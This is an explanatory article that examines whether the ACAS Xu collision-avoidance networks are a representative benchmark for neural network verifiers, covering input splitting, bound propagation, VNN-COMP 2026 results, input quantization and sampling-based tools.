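# Is ACAS Xu a representative benchmark for neural network verification?

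## What is the ACAS Xu benchmark, and how is a neural network verified?

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small neural networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Since 2017, researchers have used these networks, together with ten properties they should have, to test neural network verifiers. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as it should on every input in some region. The benchmark is named after the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, whose Xu variant is for unmanned aircraft.

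### The networks and their properties

The developers of ACAS Xu first worked with a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so the developers explored neural networks as a replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes and describes them as an early prototype.

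The table depends on seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (reduced to nine values), determine which network to use. This gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, and the speed of each aircraft.

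Each network passes its five input numbers through six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Each of these neurons takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each network has about 13,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 138 million in the largest image network in the same competition in 2026. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

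Property 3 is a typical example of a property to prove. It requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The property expresses this condition as a range for each input. The table compares these ranges with those of property 1, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder.

| Input | Property 3 | Property 1 |
|---|---|---|
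| Distance (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 55,948 to 60,760 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | −π to π |
| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | 3.10 to π | −π to π |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 980 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 960 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |
| Required output | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |

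A relative heading near π means the two aircraft are flying at each other, and at these speeds they would cover the distance between them in less than a second. An engineer would therefore worry if the network answered "clear of conflict" anywhere in this box.

Properties 5 to 10 each apply to one network. Property 7, for instance, rules out a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, so it applies only to a network built for that case. Properties 1 to 4 are more general. Katz and colleagues originally checked them on 45, 36, 42 and 42 networks respectively, but the current benchmark applies all four to all 45 networks. The benchmark therefore has 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit.

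### What a verifier has to decide

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the general form of the problem. There is a network N, a condition φ on the inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs, and the verifier must either prove that

for every x that satisfies φ, N(x) satisfies ψ,

or produce an x for which this fails. If the statement holds for every allowed input, the property is proved. If there is a counterexample, the property is violated. Competition tables write "verified" or "unsat" for the former and "falsified" or "sat" for the latter, because tools search for a counterexample and a proof amounts to showing that the search cannot be satisfied.

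A violated property does not always mean that a network is faulty. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, found counterexamples to it on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove.

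Testing can find violations but can't prove that there are none. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but between any two tested inputs of a neural network there are infinitely many untested ones. Adversarial attacks, which search for a bad input by following the network's gradients, can't prove it either, because they may miss a bad input that exists.

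### How it reaches an answer

The methods are easiest to understand on a toy network with one input x, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that adds them. The output is therefore the absolute value of x. The property to prove is that y ≤ 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. This is obvious to a person, since y never exceeds 1 on that range, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights alone.

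Bound propagation goes through the network layer by layer and computes limits on its values that hold for every input in the region. Here each hidden neuron must lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. These limits are correct, and they are enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, but they are too loose to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. They are loose because the calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which cannot happen for any single x.

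Branch and bound deals with the slack by splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones, bounding each, and splitting again any that remain undecided. One method, input splitting, cuts the region of allowed inputs into smaller boxes. The toy region can be cut at zero. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero, so y lies between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the same bounds hold for the other half, which proves the property. A real network can require many boxes. ReluVal, the verifier from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), cut the input region of one ACAS Xu property into 262,144 pieces.

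In the half where x is positive, both neurons have become stable. A stable neuron is always active (it passes its input on unchanged) or always inactive (it outputs zero) over the region under study, so it behaves like a linear function and adds no slack of its own. Much of the work in verification is making neurons stable.

ReLU splitting does this directly. The verifier chooses a neuron that is not yet stable and handles its active and inactive cases separately. In the toy network this gives the same two halves as before, but only because there is a single input. In an ACAS Xu network, an input split halves the range of one input, such as the distance, while a ReLU split in the first hidden layer cuts the five-dimensional box along a slanted plane, and splits in deeper layers cut it along kinked surfaces. Current tools choose between the two methods or combine them. PyRAT, an entrant in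 the 2026 competition, splits the inputs on smaller problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers.

ReLU splitting must eventually end, because once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network is linear and linear programming can determine whether a counterexample exists. A verifier is called complete if, given enough time, it would decide every instance of the kind it supports. A verifier that runs bound propagation only once is incomplete, because it returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose, as they are for the toy property.

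Checking every case could take an impractical amount of time, because 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations of states, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. In practice, Reluplex avoids checking most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs, by temporarily allowing a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent and then repairing the mismatch. It splits a neuron only when that neuron has needed repair five times. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the tightened bounds often made all the others stable.

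Completeness is a property of the algorithm, and its implementation can still give wrong answers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex for speed and acknowledged that they therefore could not strictly guarantee correct results. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the verifier Neurify, later reported that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples on two safe networks.

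Most verification of image networks concerns another kind of property, local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the network's classification. For a photograph of a cat, the property might be that the answer remains "cat" when each pixel shifts by up to some amount δ. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on ACAS Xu, using one network and five arbitrarily chosen inputs. For the first input, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could do so. For the fifth, it proved robustness at every δ they tried, but the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1. Each of the ten standard properties instead covers a region chosen for its meaning in flight, and the region can be very wide, as the free angles in property 1 show.

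### Why researchers adopted it

Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The ACAS Xu networks were more than ten times larger and came from a real engineering project. Katz and colleagues put their implementation and experiments online, so anyone with a new verifier could run it on the same problems and compare the results.

The benchmark's difficulty was also about right. In a preliminary test on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours, Katz and colleagues tried four general-purpose logic solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple questions. Two of the logic solvers solved none, the other two solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. The benchmark's ten properties were much harder. Reluplex needed an average of 11 minutes per network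 for property 3, more than two and a half hours for each network on which it proved property 1 (it ran out of time on four others), and 50 hours for property 6 on its single network. It never finished property 7. This range, from seconds to days, left plenty of room to show an improvement, and improvements came quickly. By September 2018, Neurify took 21 seconds for property 5, while its developers measured more than six hours for Reluplex on the same property.

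*Marabou 2.0* (2024), a paper on a later verifier, still calls the set well-studied. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform on which a user states a property once and passes it to several verifiers, says the set became a de facto benchmark because of its "low dimensionality and well-defined semantics". Both are convenient. One can write property 3 in a few lines and explain it to a pilot, which is hardly true of a condition on 150,000 pixel values. Critics, however, object to the low dimensionality.

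### The competition

Most of the recent evidence comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020 and had an ACAS Xu benchmark from the start. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of similar cost. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the results, so a benchmark of 12 instances counts as much as one of 1,080. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. For ACAS Xu the limit is 116 seconds per instance, chosen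 to keep the 186 instances within the six hours allowed per benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gives the same time limit and number of instances.

### Three criticisms

The oldest complaint is that the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. A verifier can split a five-dimensional region into pieces small enough for even rough bounds to settle each one, and the Neurify paper noted in 2018 that ReluVal could check ACAS Xu efficiently because the networks are small and have so few inputs. A second complaint is that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best tools score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them; in 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances. The last is that success on ACAS Xu transfers poorly to other networks. In the Neurify experiments, ReluVal always timed out on networks that classify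 handwritten digits from 784 pixels when each pixel was allowed to change by 5 or more. If that pattern is general, a good result on ACAS Xu is weak evidence that a verifier will work on image networks, and even weaker evidence that it will work on transformers.

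## Why do five inputs make verification easier?

A verifier can cut a five-dimensional region into many small boxes, but this is usually impractical for a region with hundreds of dimensions, because the number of boxes may double with each additional input that needs cutting. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this growth as intractable for image classification, which is why verifiers for image networks, such as the one in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), split neurons instead. The critics of ACAS Xu are right about this difference, but how much it matters for a particular property depends on how tight the bounds on each box are and how large the region is.

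### How input splitting works

Input splitting keeps a list of boxes that still need checking. At the start the list holds a single box, the whole region that the property allows. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and compute bounds on the network's outputs over it.
2. If the bounds prove the property on this box, discard the box and go on to the next.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a point in the box, such as its midpoint. If the property fails there, stop and report the counterexample.
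4. If it holds there, choose one input, cut its range in half, and put the two half-boxes on the list.

If the list runs empty, the verifier has proved the property. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

Verifiers usually halve the range of one input and leave the others unchanged, according to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). The same paper notes that input splitting works with any activation function. Splitting neurons does not give a complete verifier for smooth functions such as tanh, which have no separate active and inactive cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a more general scheme in which each item on the list pairs a box with a set of neurons whose states the verifier has fixed, so one loop can use both kinds of split.

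The method relies on bounds getting tighter as boxes get smaller. Much of the looseness comes from terms that share an input. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, the paper on ReluVal, illustrates this with 2x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The expression equals x, so its true range is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic treats 2x and x as unrelated and computes [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. If x only ranges from 0 to 0.5, the same calculation gives [−0.5, 1], which halves the excess over the true range.

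The ReluVal paper proves that something similar holds for any network with finitely many layers. Let L be a number such that the interval bounds on the output are never more than L times as wide as the input box. If the original box has width w and the verifier cuts every input range into N equal parts, the remaining error is at most

2L · w / N.

Doubling N therefore halves the guaranteed error. Smaller boxes also make more neurons stable. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) adds that splitting an input can tighten the bounds in every layer, whereas fixing the state of one neuron may not tighten the bounds in the layers before it.

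The trouble is the number of boxes. Suppose each of d inputs runs from 0 to 1 and the verifier lays a uniform grid of boxes of width w over the region. Then 1/w boxes fit along each input, so the grid has about

(1/w)^d

boxes. For w = 0.1, that is 100,000 boxes with five inputs and 10^784 with the 784 pixels of a small image. Halving the width multiplies the number of boxes by 32 in the first case and by 2^784 in the second. Only inputs that the property allows to vary count towards d. Their number is the property's effective input dimension, and it can be much smaller than the number of inputs the network has.

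A real verifier is more efficient than a grid. It stops splitting a box once the bounds show whether the property holds there, and it can split some inputs more often than others.

### A worked example

The following network is artificial, but it is simple enough to count the boxes exactly. It has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its output y is the average over all inputs of

ReLU(x_i + 1) − ReLU(x_i).

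Because x_i is never negative, each of these terms equals (x_i + 1) − x_i = 1, so y is always 1. The property to prove is that y > 0.4.

Take a box in which x_i runs from l to u. The first neuron then lies between l + 1 and u + 1, and the second between l and u. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest value of the second from the smallest value of the first and gets (l + 1) − u, which is 1 minus the width of the range. Averaging over the inputs gives

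lower limit on y = 1 − (average width of the box).

For the whole region, the average width is 1 and the lower limit is 0, which proves nothing useful. The verifier has to split the region until each box has an average width below 0.6.

With five inputs, halving one range from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average width by 0.1. Four such cuts bring it to 0.6, where the lower limit is exactly 0.4 and the property is still undecided. A fifth cut brings the average width to 0.5, which decides the property. Cutting the same input twice reduces the average width less than cutting a new one, so no order of halving needs fewer than five cuts. The verifier bounds 31 larger boxes and then the final 2^5 = 32, which takes a computer no noticeable time.

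With 784 inputs, a cut reduces the average width by at most 0.5/784, so each box needs at least 628 cuts to bring its average width below 0.6. That makes at least 2^628 boxes, a 190-digit number. Cutting somewhere other than the middle would not help enough. A box with an average width below 0.6 has a volume of less than 0.6^784, so filling the region takes more than 10^173 such boxes, whatever their shapes. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is known as the curse of dimensionality.

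But the curse of dimensionality depends on the type of bounds the verifier uses. Symbolic bounds describe each neuron with a formula in terms of the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. In this example, the two formulas are x_i + 1 and x_i. When the verifier subtracts them, x_i cancels and leaves 1, so it proves the property in a single pass without splitting, whether there are five inputs or 784.

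The size of the region matters too. If each of the 784 inputs ranged over an interval shorter than 0.6, even plain interval bounds would prove the property at once. Having only five inputs doesn't guarantee a quick proof either. To prove y > 0.9 instead of y > 0.4, the verifier needs 18 cuts per box and 262,144 boxes. It could never prove y ≥ 1 this way, even though y ≥ 1 is true, because every box has some width and the lower limit falls short of 1 by that width.

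### ReluVal

ReluVal combined symbolic bounds with input splitting in 2018. It gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound, both written as linear formulas in the inputs. Stable neurons add no error to these formulas. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0, and the upper formula with a constant if that formula can fall to zero or below. These replacements discard the input terms that the neuron shares with other neurons.

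This is why symbolic bounds still need splitting. In the absolute-value network from the previous section, both neurons are unstable when x ranges from −1 to 1, and ReluVal's rules give y ≤ 2, the same bound as plain intervals. Splitting the range at zero makes the formulas exact.

ReluVal also chooses which input to cut by estimating the largest gradient of the output with respect to each input over the box, multiplying it by the width of that input's range, and picking the input with the highest product. A small example from the paper shows why the choice matters. The network takes the distance r to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach a, between 1 and 5. Its hidden neurons compute 2r + 3a and r + a, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output is at most 20.

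Plain intervals put the output between 0 and 22. Halving the range of r only lowers the upper limit to 21, but halving the range of a lowers it to 20 and proves the property. ReluVal's rule picks the right one: the product is 2 × 4 = 8 for the angle and 1 × 2 = 2 for the distance. (Symbolic bounds would need no cut here, since the difference simplifies to r + 2a, which is at most 16.)

If the output only rises or only falls as an input increases throughout a box, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's range. It then never has to split that range, which in effect removes one dimension from the problem.

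The developers found that symbolic bounds cut the average running time by 99.99 percent compared with plain intervals. The average number of successive halvings fell by about half, and since each extra level of halving can double the number of boxes, this can reduce the number of boxes by much more than half. Using gradient and width to choose which input to split cut the time by up to 96 percent compared with splitting the inputs in a fixed order. Checking only the ends of a range cut the time by another 17 percent on average. In 2018, therefore, verifying ACAS Xu still required a well-designed input splitter.

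The table gives the total times the developers reported for the ten standard properties. A > means that Reluplex hit a time limit.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | >30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
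| 7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | >9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

The developers report an average speed-up of 200 times, but the gains are very uneven. The running time for property 6 fell from 61 hours to 47 seconds, while property 2 hardly improved and still took almost an hour per network. Property 9 took more than four hours on its single network. Some of the gain probably comes from hardware, because ReluVal also spread its boxes over several processor cores, which is hard to do with Reluplex. With those reservations, the results support the critics, because a method that cuts up the input region was faster than a specialised logic solver on all ten properties, and more than 100 times as fast on four of them.

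ReluVal also had some success with many inputs. On a network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels, it proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by up to 1, and 721 when each could change by up to 2. The share dropped quickly as the allowed change grew, as the worked example would lead us to expect. In a very small region, most neurons are stable and the formulas stay nearly exact, so having many pixels does little harm until the region is large enough to need many cuts, when it makes verification much harder.

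### Weak bounds with splitting, or strong bounds without

Two simple tools in the 2026 competition make a useful comparison. Agate, by David Shriver, combines plain interval bounds with input splitting. SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen, uses much tighter bounds and never splits. Its methods, CROWN and α-CROWN, enclose each unstable neuron between two straight lines, so they keep more of the shared terms than plain intervals do.

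The property holds in 139 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, which uses crude bounds with splitting, proved 85 of these, while SuperSimple, which uses good bounds without splitting, proved 54. The critics would predict this result for a benchmark with five inputs.

The results list instances only by number, but the first 45 are almost certainly property 1. The answers for the first 55 instances match, network by network, those that Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) published for properties 1 and 2 in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*. The table below separates the first 45 from the other true properties and adds PyRAT, which has both tight bounds and input splitting.

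| Tool | Bounds | Splits inputs? | Property 1 (45) | Other true properties (94) | Total (139) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | Plain intervals | Yes | 3 | 82 | 85 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN | No | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, which track shared terms | Yes | 45 | 94 | 139 |

SuperSimple proved property 1, which covers a wide region, on none of the 45 networks. Agate proved it on three, taking between 38 and 97 seconds for each, with a limit of 116 seconds. PyRAT proved it on all 45 in under 3 seconds each. Combining splitting with tight bounds made this property easy, though neither got far alone. Outside property 1, plain intervals and splitting were enough to prove 82 of the 94 true properties (87 percent).

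The exact numbers are only a rough guide. Agate was an early implementation, and a more mature tool with the same bounds would probably prove more within the time limit. A late bug made Agate return invalid counterexamples, which ruined its competition score but did not affect its proofs. The tools also ran on different machines, and only Agate's had a GPU. A controlled experiment would run one verifier with and without splitting. Still, most of these caveats suggest that the table understates what plain intervals can do on ACAS Xu.

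### Why few inputs are not enough

A network with five inputs can still be hard to verify. The input regions in the ACAS Xu properties are often large, and the 300 neurons allow a great many activation patterns (combinations of active and inactive neurons).

The best evidence for this comes from Bak and colleagues. Their method passes the whole input region through the network one neuron at a time and splits the set in two whenever a neuron could be either active or inactive, so the pieces are not generally boxes. Each final piece corresponds to one activation pattern that occurs in the region, and the method computes the output over that piece exactly. The number of pieces therefore measures how complicated the network is over the region.

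That number can be large. Bak and colleagues counted 338,600 patterns for property 9, and 484,555 for property 2 on one of the networks. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and their program went through hundreds of millions of patterns before it found a violation. A method that doesn't split, and instead replaces all the pieces with a single enclosing set, proved only 68 of the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, about half of the 135 that are true.

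Their timings also show how much verification time depends on the input region. Properties 1 and 3 apply to the same 45 networks with the same five inputs, but the median time on a laptop was 84 seconds for property 1 and about 1 second for property 3, whose region is a small box around a head-on approach.

Even with five inputs, cutting the region into boxes is not always the best approach. On property 9, enumerating the patterns took 88 seconds, while Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, took 393 seconds and ERAN, another verifier, took 318. ERAN used a strategy written specially for this property, which first divides the region into 6,300 boxes. Bak and colleagues note that the comparison does not include the time someone spent finding the number 6,300.

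But the same evidence partly supports the critics, because the enumeration is easier with few inputs. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat surface in the input space. Fifty such surfaces can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, although 50 neurons have about 10^15 combinations of states. Within each piece, the second layer's inputs are linear functions of the five original inputs, so the same limit applies there and, by the same reasoning, in each of the six layers. This reduces the maximum number of combinations for the whole network from 2^300 to a 39-digit number. With 50 or more inputs, the geometry no longer reduces the maximum.

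The networks produce only hundreds of thousands of activation patterns, a tiny fraction of the 39-digit ceiling. Verification would be hopeless if they came anywhere near that ceiling. Having few inputs explains some of the gap, but the trained weights and the chosen input regions must explain the rest, so another network with five inputs might not have so few patterns.

Having few inputs also keeps the linear programs small. Bak and colleagues describe every set by its position in the original input space, so the linear programs their method solves have only five variables, however many neurons the set has passed through. The method also worked on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs when the allowed change to the image was small enough. But they consider it the wrong approach for such networks because the number of patterns soon becomes too large.

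*ReachLipBnB* (2022), which deals with neural networks that control moving systems, recommends input splitting for problems with few inputs and large input sets. ACAS Xu fits that description well. A low input dimension makes a family of methods practical, and in 2026 even a crude one proved most of the true properties. But having few inputs does not make every problem easy. On LSNC-ReLU, a competition benchmark with six inputs and only 275 parameters, just two tools proved any property.

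## Can the ACAS Xu networks be checked without analysing them?

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so one can learn a lot about it by running it many times. An engineer who rounds the inputs to a finite grid can run the network on every grid point and settle any property of the rounded system exactly. Without rounding, a few thousand well-chosen runs will often indicate whether a property holds. Neither approach works for images, which supports the critics of ACAS Xu. But they don't verify the networks in the benchmark, because rounding changes the network and sampling can't prove that a property holds.

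### Rounding the inputs

The lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks replace has entries only at certain grid points. Between those points the networks fill in scores of their own. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, propose to remove this freedom. They put an extra layer in front of the network that rounds each input to a grid value. If f is the original network and q the rounding, the aircraft would run

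f_q(x) = f(q(x)).

For an input with evenly spaced grid values, a step s and an offset b, the rule is

q(x) = s · round((x − b) / s) + b.

For an unevenly spaced input, such as the distance, q rounds to the closest value in a list. The angle to the intruder has 41 evenly spaced values between −π and π, 9 degrees apart, so the layer rounds 20 degrees to 18.

The rounding doesn't change inputs that are already on the table's grid points, so one can add the layer to a trained network without retraining it. For any other input, the network returns its output for the closest grid point. This is nearest-neighbour lookup with the network in place of the table. Jia and Rinard point to earlier simulations in which nearest-neighbour lookup in the table itself gave effective collision avoidance advice.

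The verifier can then list every grid point to which some allowed input rounds, run the network on each, and check the output, without bounds or splitting. The list is finite, so this either finds a violation or proves the property. It takes at most one run per grid point, and a single pass over the grid can check any number of properties. The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so the method works for any architecture that one can run.

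Enumeration also avoids a problem with floating-point numbers. Most verifiers analyse an idealised network, while a real computer rounds after each operation, and this mismatch led Reluplex to return false counterexamples. If the enumeration runs on the software and hardware that will fly, or on an accurate simulation of them, it checks the outputs the aircraft will get, including rounding errors. A run on another machine doesn't give quite the same assurance because, as Ladner and colleagues note, different implementations of the same network can give slightly different outputs. The 2026 competition fixed one software version for judging counterexamples partly for this reason.

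### What enumeration costs

Jia and Rinard's grid has 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each aircraft, which gives

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points.

Jia and Rinard adapted HorizontalCAS, an open-source relative of ACAS Xu, and trained two networks of their own. They did not use the original 45 networks because the developers could not share the training data, for regulatory reasons, and the original speed grid is not public. They checked only property 9, because the other properties cover inputs outside their grid. The table gives the times in seconds.

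| Method | Small network (5 hidden layers of 50) | Large network (7 hidden layers of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, several cores | 0.622 | 171.239 |
| Enumeration, 60 points for property 9, one core | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 points, one core | 0.384 | 0.866 |

The paper claims a speed-up of tens of thousands of times, which is true of the large network when enumeration covers only the 60 points. For the whole grid, the speed-up is about 200-fold on the large network and less than twofold on the small one. The growth in running time is more informative. ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while enumerating the grid took just over twice as long. Checking a property by enumeration also never takes longer than enumerating the full grid, however wide the property's region. That includes property 7, which took Bak and colleagues' path enumeration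 1.7 hours on the original network, according to Jia and Rinard.

These timings don't carry over directly to the benchmark. In 2018 ReluVal took hours on property 9 with the original network, which has only one more hidden layer than the small network here. The new network may be much easier to verify, or ReluVal may have found a violation early. Jia and Rinard report times but no verdicts. The count of 60 also looks slightly too low, because it seems to include only grid points inside property 9's range. The property allows angles down to −0.4, which rounds to −0.47, outside that range. Checking the whole grid would cover the missing points.

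A finer grid is still practical to check. With 50 levels for each of the five inputs, there are 50^5 = 312.5 million cases, which would take a little over five minutes at the speed Jia and Rinard measured on the large network. An image with 784 pixels has 2^784 cases, or about 10^236, even with only two levels per pixel, which is more than any computer could ever check.

Digital images already have whole-number pixel values, so they need no rounding layer, but there are still too many possible images to check individually. If each of 784 pixels may go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay the same, there are 3^784 images, or about 10^374. ReluVal analysed the network instead, and proved it robust to changes of this size for most of the handwritten digits tested. For a five-input controller, however, a developer who can accept rounding may not need a verifier.

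### Which network has been checked?

A proof that relies on input quantization applies to the rounded version of the network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe input quantization as a change to how the system executes. If the developers fly the rounded version, the proof covers exactly the system in use. But the benchmark is about the original networks, and checking the grid points doesn't establish what those networks do between those points.

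A network with one input and three hidden neurons shows why:

y = 10 · ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10 · ReLU(x − 0.6).

Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1, the grid consists of 0 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 0.5. The original network returns 0 at both grid points, so the rounded network always returns 0 and satisfies the property. But the original network returns 1 at x = 0.5, which violates the property. Adding 0.5 to the grid would reveal this spike, but a narrower one could lie between the points of any finite grid. Ruling out spikes requires analysing the weights to find a limit on how fast the output can change.

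If the rounded network fails at a grid point inside the allowed region, the original network fails there too, because the two agree at grid points. Bak and Tran use rounding to search for collisions over whole flights, in which the network's advice steers the aircraft from second to second. When they could not prove the rounded system safe, they refined the rounding until they found collisions that also occur in the original system.

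Nobody has measured how much rounding reduces accuracy on these networks. Jia and Rinard report that their small network recommends the same action as the table on 96.87 percent of its entries, and their large one on 98.54 percent. These figures measure only how well the networks compress the table, because rounding has no effect at the grid points. Between grid points the rounding can be substantial. At a distance of 10 kilometres, half a step in angle moves the intruder sideways by almost 800 metres. On this grid, all the angles that property 3 allows would round to a single value, as would all the headings it allows. The simulations of table lookup suggest that an aircraft can tolerate this, but a developer would want to repeat them with the rounded network.

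### Sampling instead of proving

SobolBox, which Sarthak Das entered in the 2026 competition, treats the network as a black box and does not try to prove the property. It first runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which are spread more evenly than random samples, and stops if one violates the property. Otherwise, it starts two optimisers from the points with the most extreme outputs to look for still larger or smaller values, then searches near the results for counterexamples. If it finds none and the observed range of outputs is compatible only with the property being true, it returns "unsat", as a verifier does after a proof.

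Unlike bound propagation, sampling may give too narrow a range, because the network's output may fall outside that range at an untested point. The description of SobolBox in the competition report therefore calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

SobolBox nevertheless gave no wrong answers on ACAS Xu. It found 42 of the 47 violations, each in less than half a second, and correctly reported that 115 of the 139 true properties hold, taking 65 to 69 seconds for each. Agate, SuperSimple and n2v (a new verifier from Vanderbilt University) prove their answers, unlike SobolBox, but settled fewer of the true properties. On property 1, SobolBox was right about all 45 networks, while Agate and SuperSimple proved almost nothing.

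This success depends closely on the number of inputs, as the other benchmarks show. The table compares six of them, using results that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | True properties answered correctly | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic networks) | 2 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 12 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 of 59 | 1 of 1 |
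| ACAS Xu | 5 | 115 of 139 | 42 of 47 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 12 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 2 to 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 0 of 418 | 203 of 662 |

Of SobolBox's 204 correct "unsat" answers, 203 were on the four benchmarks at the top of the table. On networks with 30 inputs it gave none, and it missed more than two thirds of the 662 violations. SuperSimple found all of them with an attack that follows the network's gradients. The cersyve networks have few inputs, but SobolBox could not settle any of their true properties, so a small number of inputs doesn't guarantee success.

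This evidence shows only that the right answers for ACAS Xu are easy to guess. Proving them can still be hard, as it was for Agate and SuperSimple on property 1. A table of correct answers doesn't distinguish guessing from proving, and on a low-dimensional benchmark a tool can do well with only one of the two.

### The risk of an unproved answer

Two penalties reduced SobolBox's score to 0 on the cGAN benchmark, whose networks also have five inputs. These inputs control a generated picture of a road with a vehicle ahead. SobolBox answered the other 19 of the 21 instances correctly, which earned 190 points, but the penalties subtracted 300 and left it with −110. Both penalised properties are violated, so it had most likely reported that they held, although an invalid counterexample would bring the same penalty. If it had reported only the ten violations it found, it would have scored 50.

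An earlier tool by the same author, *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025), had a similar problem on ACAS Xu itself. It started from only 100 sample points per problem and, in 50 checks on five of the networks, returned "holds" 20 times, including for property 2 on networks 4_1 and 5_1. If the 2026 results list the instances in the usual order, both of those answers were wrong, and SobolBox found a counterexample to each in less than 0.3 seconds. Better sampling fixed these two cases, but the method doesn't show how many samples are enough. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* partly fills this gap by proving error bounds for samples that cover the inputs densely enough, and it demonstrates the method on ACAS Xu. However, it deals with uncertain inputs described by probabilities, so it addresses a different problem from the standard benchmark.

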